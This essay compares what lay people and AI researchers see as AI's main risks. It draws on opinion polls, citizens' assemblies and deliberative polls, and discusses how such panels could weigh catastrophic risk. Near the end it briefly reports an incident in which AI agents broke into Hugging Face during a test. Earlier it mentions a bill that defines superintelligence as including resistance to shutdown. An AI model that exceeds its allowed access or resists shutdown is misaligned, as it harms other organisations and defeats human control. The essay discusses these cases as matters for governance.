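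The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers at the start of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Even so, most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its wider effects on society. The sample is too small for precise figures, but this combination of views resembles the earlier surveys' findings.

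### What people say without deliberating

In ordinary polls, many people say AI might destroy humanity. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought this somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post. In the same survey, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

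Public First, a British polling firm, asked a similar question for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian news article, reports these results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 55–65%, depending on the country |
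| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 12% on average |
| The risk is very low or does not exist | 22–33% |
| Pause the development of more powerful AI | 45–51% |
| Continue it for the sake of the benefits | 31–40% |

The first figure was probably higher because the poll took place less than a week after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. But the timing can't fully explain the result, because the YouGov survey found majority concern in the United States almost a year earlier.

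Polls about policy are even more sensitive to wording. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September 2026 survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, in which 68% supported and 25% opposed a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes resisting human attempts to shut it down, which very few people want in a product. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for restraint looks real, but its strength depends on whether the question is about slowing, pausing or banning.

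The public's answers may be closer to the experts' than they look, because Public First offered verbal categories while AI Impacts asked for a percentage. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably call that a moderate risk, and about half of the researchers gave at least 10%. In the Swiss questionnaire, which used a different scale, people were about as worried as researchers about false information but more worried about losing control of AI.

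The larger difference is over benefits. Portfolio reports that in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar difference using a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. In their comparison, 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. People who expect little benefit from AI have less reason to accept any risk from it.

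In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public also predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. Experts thought generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. High public concern about extinction therefore can't come simply from overestimating how fast AI is progressing.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) collects lay views from around the world through its Global Dialogues. According to CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the amount of oversight people want often depends on whether their society leans towards trusting institutions or technology. People in Asia have relatively high trust in AI companies (31.9%) and lower trust in government, while the reverse is true in Europe. These findings concern trust and trade-offs, not which dangers people rank highest, but they suggest that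 the American public may want something quite different from the Indian public.

### The exercises side by side

The table covers the completed exercises with known lay priorities or a defined agenda. It leaves out the Singapore workshops, the South Korean panel (whose proposals are not due until November) and the Edinburgh assembly (most of whose members came from interested professions). "Not asked" means the organisers set the agenda and no known question covered catastrophic risk.

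| Exercise | Agenda | Top priorities | Catastrophic concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking for OpenAI, June 2023 | Organisers' statements plus participants' additions | Oversight, understanding, governance; misuse first among harms | Prompted, at least weakly: AI "taking over" came sixth of fifteen |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Open, but only for a chatbot's rules | No ranking; more weight than Anthropic on objectivity and disability access | Partly volunteered: rules against AI ruling or eradicating people |
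| Recursive Public, 2023 | Open | Environment, equality, concentrated power, digital rights, international governance | Absent as a theme; volunteered remarks on an arms race and AGI |
| Meta and Stanford on chatbots, October 2023 | Closed | Disclosure, consent, no romance | Not asked |
| People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | Open | A public say, training for work, education, transparency | Probably prompted: weapons of mass destruction, in its review only; "wrong hands" volunteered earlier |
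| Belgian panel, 2024 | Open | Work, education, deepfakes, environment, human involvement | Extinction and biological weapons absent; AI in war partly prompted |
| Meta and Stanford on agents, October 2024 | Closed | Choice over memory, transparency | Not asked, as far as published |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | Closed set of prompts | No ranking; disagreement over political and sexual content | Not asked |
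| Stanford on the Colorado act, October 2025 | Closed | Subject fixed as algorithms in work, healthcare and housing | Not asked |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | Open, with a national focus | Role of the state, healthy use, work, origin of content, responsible practice | Prompted in the questionnaire; absent from the proposals |
| Industry-Wide Forum on agents, November 2025 | Closed | Privacy, approval before final actions | Not asked, as far as published |
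| Meta and Stanford on smart glasses, November 2025 | Closed | Recording only at the user's direction | Not asked, as far as published |
| European panel on democratic resilience | Limited to democracy | Participation, reliable information, social cohesion | Outside the subject |

Seven of the thirteen exercises, including all the deliberative polls, did not cover catastrophe, so they don't show how lay people rank it. Only the other six allow a comparison with experts, and of those only the risk ranking made participants choose between catastrophic and ordinary harms. Its participants had no expert sessions or discussion beforehand, so there is still no good measure of how lay people rank catastrophe after studying it.

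### Where lay people and experts agree

Both groups want stronger rules. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew's survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they shared the public's wish for more regulation, despite being far more optimistic. Lay people made similar demands in the risk ranking and in Belgium and Switzerland. But the two groups might still want different laws. For example, one might choose a law that requires tests for help with biological weapons, and the other a law that requires labels on songs.

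Among harms, lay people and researchers agree most clearly on misuse. It was researchers' most common worry in the open question and the harm lay people ranked highest. The People's Panel also raised catastrophe in terms of misuse. Lay people rarely specify a pathogen, while the AI Impacts survey asked researchers about engineered viruses directly. The People's Panel's request suggests that a panel given the same scenario would very likely express similar concern.

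Both groups also want people to stay in control, though they often mean different things by it. The Stanford participants wanted to approve an agent's actions, the Belgians wanted people involved in decisions, and the Swiss rejected AI making decisions for them. Bengio and colleagues cover this kind of control under autonomy and treat loss of control as a separate risk. The evidence they cite on autonomy weakens the case for relying on people to approve an agent's actions. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

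Lay people and experts have moved closer together on overreliance. The top statement in the 2023 risk ranking was about overreliance, and in 2026 the international report devoted a section to autonomy, including early evidence that heavy reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. Lay people did not discover the problem, since OpenAI had already noted it in 2023, but experts' later evidence suggests that giving it such prominence was sensible.

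### Where the emphasis differs

Lay people put jobs near the top when they write proposals, as all three citizens' panels did, but lower when they rank risks, as in the ranking for OpenAI and the Swiss questionnaire. Researchers put jobs fourth among their main worries, so it seems unlikely that only lay people worry about them. Jobs probably come higher on the panels' lists because remedies such as retraining are easy to propose.

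Experts largely share the lay concern about inequality, too. About seven in ten researchers in the AI Impacts survey were seriously concerned about it, and a large majority of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worried that AI would harm some people more than others. As with extinction, few (3.8%) named it as their greatest worry. The People's Panel set a red line against greater inequality but devoted no recommendation to it.

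Whether lay and expert priorities differ on data protection depends on which experts are compared. Data protection was the most popular priority in the Swiss questionnaire, but the 2026 international report leaves privacy out. In O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison, however, researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. Nearly half of the academic researchers also thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images, compared with 37% of the public, though many members of the public answered "don't know".

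The difference looks greatest on public participation. The People's Panel asked for a formal role for citizens, while only 0.1% of researchers (a handful of people) named the lack of public involvement as their main worry. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the panel's hosts campaigned for public involvement, and someone who has just spent four days being consulted will think of consultation more readily than someone filling in a form at work. Researchers might well support a formal role for citizens if a survey asked them directly.

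Attitudes to speed are harder to compare. In 2024 the Belgian panel wanted Europe to keep up a rapid pace, whereas about half of the respondents in each country in the 2026 Politico poll wanted to pause more powerful systems. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, adds that in several countries a considerable share would accept falling behind other states in exchange for safer development, which is nearly the opposite of the Belgian view. Deliberation may have made the Belgians keener on AI, but the countries, questions and years also differ. The researchers were almost evenly divided between wanting faster and slower development.

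Lay and expert views cannot be compared on some questions because one group did not address them. The panels did not estimate the chance of extinction, and no exercise asked lay people which test results should stop a company from releasing a model, a question which experts debate. The researchers did not say whether a chatbot should remember its users.

### Two readings of the difference

On one reading, lay panels correct an expert agenda that has become too narrow. O'Donovan and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey gives the argument some support, because the panels' everyday worries are also the ones most AI researchers name first. On this view, the list of risks that governments took to Bletchley was the unusual one, and the public and ordinary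 researchers are redirecting attention to the harms they can see.

The survey and the People's Panel are not independent sources of evidence, however. Public Voices in AI's *How to build the AI-enabled society* says that its consortium, which included O'Donovan and Stilgoe's centre at University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and worked with the People's Panel, whose members guided the development of its research. Stilgoe had also been one of the panel's expert witnesses. People with similar views about participation therefore helped to produce both pieces of evidence, though this does not make the numbers wrong.

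To support this reading, panels would need to identify harms that governments neglect and that better policy could reduce, not just repeat what most researchers already believe. The Belgian complaint that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk is a good candidate, because it points to a specific rule and researchers worry about deepfakes too. Panels would also need to hear a strong argument about catastrophe, with an advocate to question, and still put other harms first. The People's Panel had only a recording of the summit, and after watching it asked for more on mass destruction.

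Lay panels may instead give too little weight to rare, severe harms. People judge dangers partly by what they have seen, and nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people has the same expected death toll as a certain loss of 100,000 lives, but the certain loss is much easier to imagine and will probably get more attention. The missing proposals in Belgium and Switzerland fit this explanation.

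But a low place on a list does not prove that people have weighed a danger badly. Its priority should depend on roughly three things:

priority = chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that action would prevent

Suppose that errors by medical AI are certain to kill 20,000 people, and that better testing would prevent half of those deaths, saving 10,000 lives. A policy that cuts the chance of the larger disaster by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, also saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Choosing medical testing would therefore not be a mistake, even though the disaster's expected toll is five times as high. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, testing would save ten times as many lives in expectation as the disaster policy. A panel that puts the chance at 10%, as the median researcher does, should strongly prefer the disaster policy, provided it trusts the policy to work.

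Majorities in all six countries polled said there was at least a moderate risk of catastrophe, which is also evidence against the idea that people simply fail to imagine it. Most AI researchers leave catastrophe out of their first answer too, so if this is a bias, it is not specific to lay people. The panels may lack ideas about what to do about catastrophe more than they lack fear of it, so the People's Panel's word "practical" seems apt. Showing that lay people give catastrophe too little weight would therefore require evidence that they still neglect it after hearing a credible range of probabilities and some concrete safeguards. It would also require reasonably trustworthy probabilities, and the researchers' own estimates are not precise enough to show that anyone else's priorities are wrong.

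A fairly simple study could test both readings. Organisers could give researchers and a randomly selected panel the same scenarios, estimates and safeguards, have them hear from advocates for prioritising present harms and for prioritising catastrophic ones, and then ask each person to divide a fixed safety budget. They could also ask for each person's own probability estimates before and after the briefing, and keep a control group. If the two groups divided the budget similarly once they accepted similar probabilities, their original difference would have been mostly about facts. If they still divided it differently, the disagreement would be about values, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

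## What silence about catastrophe does and does not show

The Belgian and Swiss panels each spent days on AI and proposed nothing about extinction or pathogens. The published results of the deliberative polls don't mention such fears either. It is tempting to conclude that people who have learned about AI don't consider catastrophe a priority. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The participants were informed about AI.
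2. They were free to name their main concerns.
3. They did not name catastrophe.
4. Therefore, they do not see it as a priority.

If an exercise had a closed agenda, silence about catastrophe is not evidence that participants were unconcerned, because they could not add a concern to the results. If the agenda was open, silence is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because the panels do not appear to have heard a full case about catastrophic risk, and a worry can be common among members without becoming a proposal.

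### What participants had learned

Most participants learned about AI, but a person can learn a lot about chatbots, deepfakes and retraining without hearing how a model might help someone make a pathogen. Experts would consider that a serious gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of more than 200 experts, lists weapons and cyberattacks among the most important risks, along with dangerous AI capabilities, concentrated power and false information. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a market crash with no deaths could count.

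The choice of speakers matters because participants tend to discuss what speakers bring up. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* examines the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, in which 99 people considered abortion, ageing and climate change, among other issues. The researchers used software to compare the topics of 64 expert presentations with those of 24 question-and-answer sessions. The sessions regularly returned to topics the experts had raised, especially when the experts had concentrated on one topic. Opening addresses had no such effect. The researchers conclude that experts structured the later discussion but did not dominate it.

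This evidence is only suggestive. The members talked among themselves in private, so the researchers had to use the public sessions as a stand-in, and questions to a speaker will naturally be about her talk. But they also cite Muradova and colleagues, who found that participants were more likely to recommend proposals that several experts had repeated. If the same is true of AI panels, one whose speakers discuss schools, jobs and digital sovereignty will probably make recommendations about those subjects. Its list would then omit pathogens partly because of whom the organisers invited.

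### What participants could put in the results

How freely members can raise a concern depends on the agenda. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, studied or advised such assemblies. He describes agenda-setting as the choice of the issue, the way organisers frame it, and the sub-themes or proposals they let members discuss. Finland's climate assembly assessed 14 proposals that the government had written. France's gave members much more freedom, and they proposed changing the constitution to make ecocide a crime. In the deliberative polls on AI, as in Finland, participants assessed proposals written by others.

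Framing can also restrict an agenda that is formally open. Some of Pfeffer's interviewees advised organisers to keep to matters that the authority receiving the proposals can act on, because governments tend to discard the rest. Others objected that environmental problems cross borders and that this advice would rule out the larger changes. Frontier AI raises the same problem. Which authority the members were addressing may help explain why the Swiss kept mostly to national remedies while the Belgians, who had European institutions in mind, asked for global agreements.

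### Small panels and rare views

A small panel can also miss a view by chance. Suppose 10% of the population consider catastrophe the most important AI issue. In a simple random draw of *n* people, the chance that none holds this view is 0.9 to the power *n*. The table gives this chance for panels the size of the English, Swiss and Belgian ones, both for this view and for one held by 5% of the population.

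| Members | View held by 5% is missing | View held by 10% is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 57% | 31% |
| 40 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

None of these panels was a simple random draw. The People's Panel came from an opt-in list, and all three lotteries chose members to balance their traits. People who volunteer to discuss AI may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than others. The figures are therefore rough, but they show that a panel of 11 could easily include nobody with a view that millions of people hold.

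But chance cannot explain the Swiss result. About 40% of the people who answered the questionnaire chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of up to two priorities. The EPFL AI Center drew its 40 members from those respondents. If the members had similar views, about 16 would have chosen it, and the chance of drawing nobody who did would be about one in 750 million. Some members may have changed their minds during the four days, but some almost certainly arrived with the worry, and it did not reach the list of proposals.

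### How far silence should change a belief

A second illustration shows how much an absent concern can tell an observer. Suppose she starts with even odds that a panel's members rank catastrophe high, and then learns that it does not appear in their results. Call the chance of that silence *a* if they do rank it high and *b* if they do not. By Bayes' rule,

probability that they rank it high, given silence = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

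The formula is this simple only because the starting odds are even. The values of *a* and *b* in the table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed agenda | 0.90 | 0.98 | 48% |
| Open agenda | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Open agenda, but worries often fail to become proposals | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% |

Under a closed agenda, silence is likely whatever people think, so it barely moves the probability from 50%. The value of *a* is slightly below 1 because a concern from outside the questionnaire can still reach the report, as job displacement did in the first Stanford poll on chatbots. Under an open agenda, silence lowers the probability to 20%.

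But the 20% figure assumes that four in five panels that rank catastrophe high would say so in their results. The Swiss case suggests that this share is too high for an assembly that has to write proposals, so the last row, in which silence lowers the probability only to 40%, may be more accurate.

The Belgian and Swiss panels both wrote proposals for policymakers after hearing little about catastrophe, so whatever kept the subject off one list probably helped to keep it off the other. The second silence therefore adds less evidence than it would if the two were independent. If they were, the two silences together would lower the probability to 6% with the values in the second row and to 31% with those in the third.

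Members of the People's Panel did name catastrophe. In their review, they asked for protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

### From a worry to a recommendation

Before a worry appears in a report, a member has to raise it, her group has to take it up, and someone has to turn it into a proposal that most of the others will support. Pfeffer reports the view that a need for consensus can prevent more far-reaching agendas. The need for consensus can also exclude worries that only a minority shares, even when that minority considers them extremely important. If four of forty members fear a pandemic above all else and the rest are unsure, the group may reasonably choose a recommendation on training instead.

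Dividing the work has a similar effect. The Swiss assembly formed five groups, one for each of its final issues. None of these issues was dangerous AI, so no group was assigned to write a proposal about it. The full assembly could debate the proposals, but they were all about other subjects.

Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition dealt with part of this problem. The organisers limited it to nine proposals, so that members had to decide what mattered most, and included minority statements in the final report. In a panel on AI, minority statements would let members who feared pathogens say so without having to persuade everyone else. They would also show whether the panel had no such members or had outvoted them. The Belgian panel recorded disagreements only about messages that had already reached the final text.

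Even then, someone has to summarise what people said. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when organisers give transcripts to a language model and present its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe the result as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. The paper favours tools that point out views a group has passed over, or strong objections left unanswered as a consensus emerges. Comparing reports written with and without such tools would be a useful test of this design argument.

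Summaries by people can have the same fault, as when the published chapter on the People's Panel left out the panel's request about mass destruction. A list of widely supported statements also leaves out any warning that divided voters. Devine and colleagues used language models to help map the results of the Recursive Public pilot. Of its 389 statements, they highlight 171 that at least 90% of voters supported.

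### If organisers put catastrophe on the agenda

Organisers could address this by telling participants about catastrophic risk and asking what they think. The objection is that organisers would then create the concern they report. In an extreme case, a panel would hear one frightening speaker and vote an hour later.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. A structured conversation about his arguments followed the talk. The audience had chosen to attend a book talk on human extinction, and Soares was the main speaker. The paper compares their answers with earlier surveys of researchers, students and the general public. This provides some context, but it cannot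 show how much of any change in views came from the strength of the arguments and how much from hearing mostly one side.

A rise in concern after a briefing can be reasonable, just as a talk on smoking can reasonably make an audience more worried about cancer. Deliberation is supposed to change minds when people learn something relevant. The rise is a problem if it depends on a one-sided briefing and would disappear once a competent opponent had replied.

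Leaving catastrophe out isn't neutral either. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) points out that commissioners' interests shape a mini-public from the start. Abortion reached the Irish assembly's agenda because an independent member of parliament made it a condition for supporting a minority government. The members still had to learn about abortion and reach their own conclusions, so that political bargain is a poor reason to dismiss what they recommended.

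Organisers can limit their own influence by having competing witnesses question each other, such as one who thinks frontier risk is urgent and another who thinks it distracts from present harms. The Irish research suggests that who presents each side also matters, because participants reacted less strongly to female experts. If every witness on one side is a man and every witness on the other is a woman, the comparison is unfair. Rotating the speakers between small groups would also help.

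A control group, like those in the Stanford polls, shows how much the whole event changed people's minds but not which part of it did. A participant who becomes more worried might have been persuaded by the briefing, a witness or another participant.

Randomising the briefings can isolate the effect of the agenda. Suppose a poll has 40 groups of ten people. The organisers give 20 randomly chosen groups a chapter on weapons and loss of control, with arguments on both sides, and give the other 20 a chapter of equal length on copyright. Everyone then deliberates and names three priorities for AI policy. If 45% of people in the first set of groups name catastrophe and 25% in the second do, the chapter on weapons and loss of control raised the figure by 20 percentage points compared with the copyright chapter. The 25% is closer to the share who would raise catastrophe unprompted, though members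 could still have heard about the danger elsewhere.

Neither percentage would be the public's true opinion, since one describes people who have considered the danger and the other describes people whose organisers did not mention it. Publishing both would let readers see how much the agenda mattered. Because people in the same group influence one another, the organisers would have to assign whole groups rather than individuals to each agenda, and 400 participants would give less precise results than 400 people answering separately. None of the main AI exercises appears to have tried this.

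### Findings from before the summer of 2026

Nearly all the exercises took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Most participants would therefore have heard of AI agents attacking another company only as a hypothetical example, if at all. A fair briefing on agents for a panel meeting now could hardly leave out the Hugging Face incident.

This limits the older findings about agents more than those about deepfakes or jobs. Participants in the industry-wide forum of November 2025 liked having an agent ask for approval before it finalised an action. They might still like it today, but some would surely ask what happens if the agent goes ahead anyway. Members of the 2023 People's Panel drew some of their reassurance from the limits of that year's chatbots.

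The incident's effect on people's priorities is harder to predict. It will probably make loss of control easier to imagine, and so more likely to come up when a facilitator asks an open question. But participants might also decide that one company ran a careless test and that better security is the answer. Polls found widespread fear of uncontrollable AI well before July, so the incident may do more to turn that fear into proposals than to create new fear. Because the incident did not involve a pathogen, there is less reason to expect it to lead people to raise biological weapons.

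Silence from a new panel would also be stronger evidence than silence from an old one. If members heard about the incident, had an open agenda and still left loss of control off their list, it would be much less plausible that they had never thought of it. The South Korean panel of September 2026 had too narrow a subject to test this.

### What an AI assembly could decide

An assembly on frontier AI needs a question that lay people can answer well. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* divides the work into four tasks:

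| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will accept | An assembly |
| Diagnose a technical incident | Specialists |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits an assembly helped to set in advance |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly, afterwards |

Specialists should handle the diagnosis because it has to be quick and requires detailed knowledge that could create new dangers if shared widely. An assembly can debate how much risk of a man-made pandemic is acceptable without seeing the instructions a model gave for making a virus.

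The Hugging Face attack can illustrate the division. Before such an event, an assembly might decide that a regulator can order a company to switch off its agents for three days without going to court, as long as the regulator publishes its reasons within a week. During the attack, engineers would work out what the agents were doing, and officials would decide whether to use the power. Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the officials had used it properly.

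This division spares lay people technical work such as examining server logs. But decisions about acceptable risk are not fully separate from technical judgement. Suppose an assembly allows the release of a model only if the chance that it contributes to a mass-casualty attack is below one in 10,000. The decision depends on who estimates that chance, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. A company that makes its own estimate would have a strong interest in a low one. The assembly would also need to say who should make the estimate, who has to prove what, and what should happen when estimates conflict. These are questions about trust and fairness, which lay people can answer.

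Pfeffer's interviewees similarly disagreed about whether a subject can be too technical for an assembly. Some thought members could be overwhelmed, while others pointed to successful mini-publics on genetic engineering. But both sides could accept that experts should work out which mix of power stations gives the lowest electricity price, and that citizens can advise on how to balance price against fairness and emissions. For AI, specialists would choose the tests for whether a model helps with weapons, and citizens would advise on how much delay or lost usefulness to accept to reduce the danger.

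Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes using AI companies' best models to ask hundreds of millions of people about AI, including what it should never be allowed to do. This open question is good for detecting volunteered concern because it invites people to name a limit without suggesting one. With that many respondents, a view held by 10% of people would certainly be present. But if the companies' models also summarised the answers, the companies would be involved in both asking the questions and reporting the results. Independent researchers would need access to the original answers to check for warnings the summary had missed.

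Citizens could decide what an assembly discusses. Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, describe a 1970 proposal by the political theorist Robert Dahl for a body of about 1,000 randomly selected citizens who would deliberate for a year, meeting by telecommunications. A separate body could set the agenda, and others could deal with the major topics. In eastern Belgium, citizens already choose the subjects for their assemblies. If they did so for frontier AI, neither the companies nor the campaigners would decide whether an assembly discussed catastrophic risk. Experience in Denmark suggests that people choosing an agenda also need expert information, so the organisers would still have to make sure that they heard serious cases both for including catastrophe and for leaving it out.
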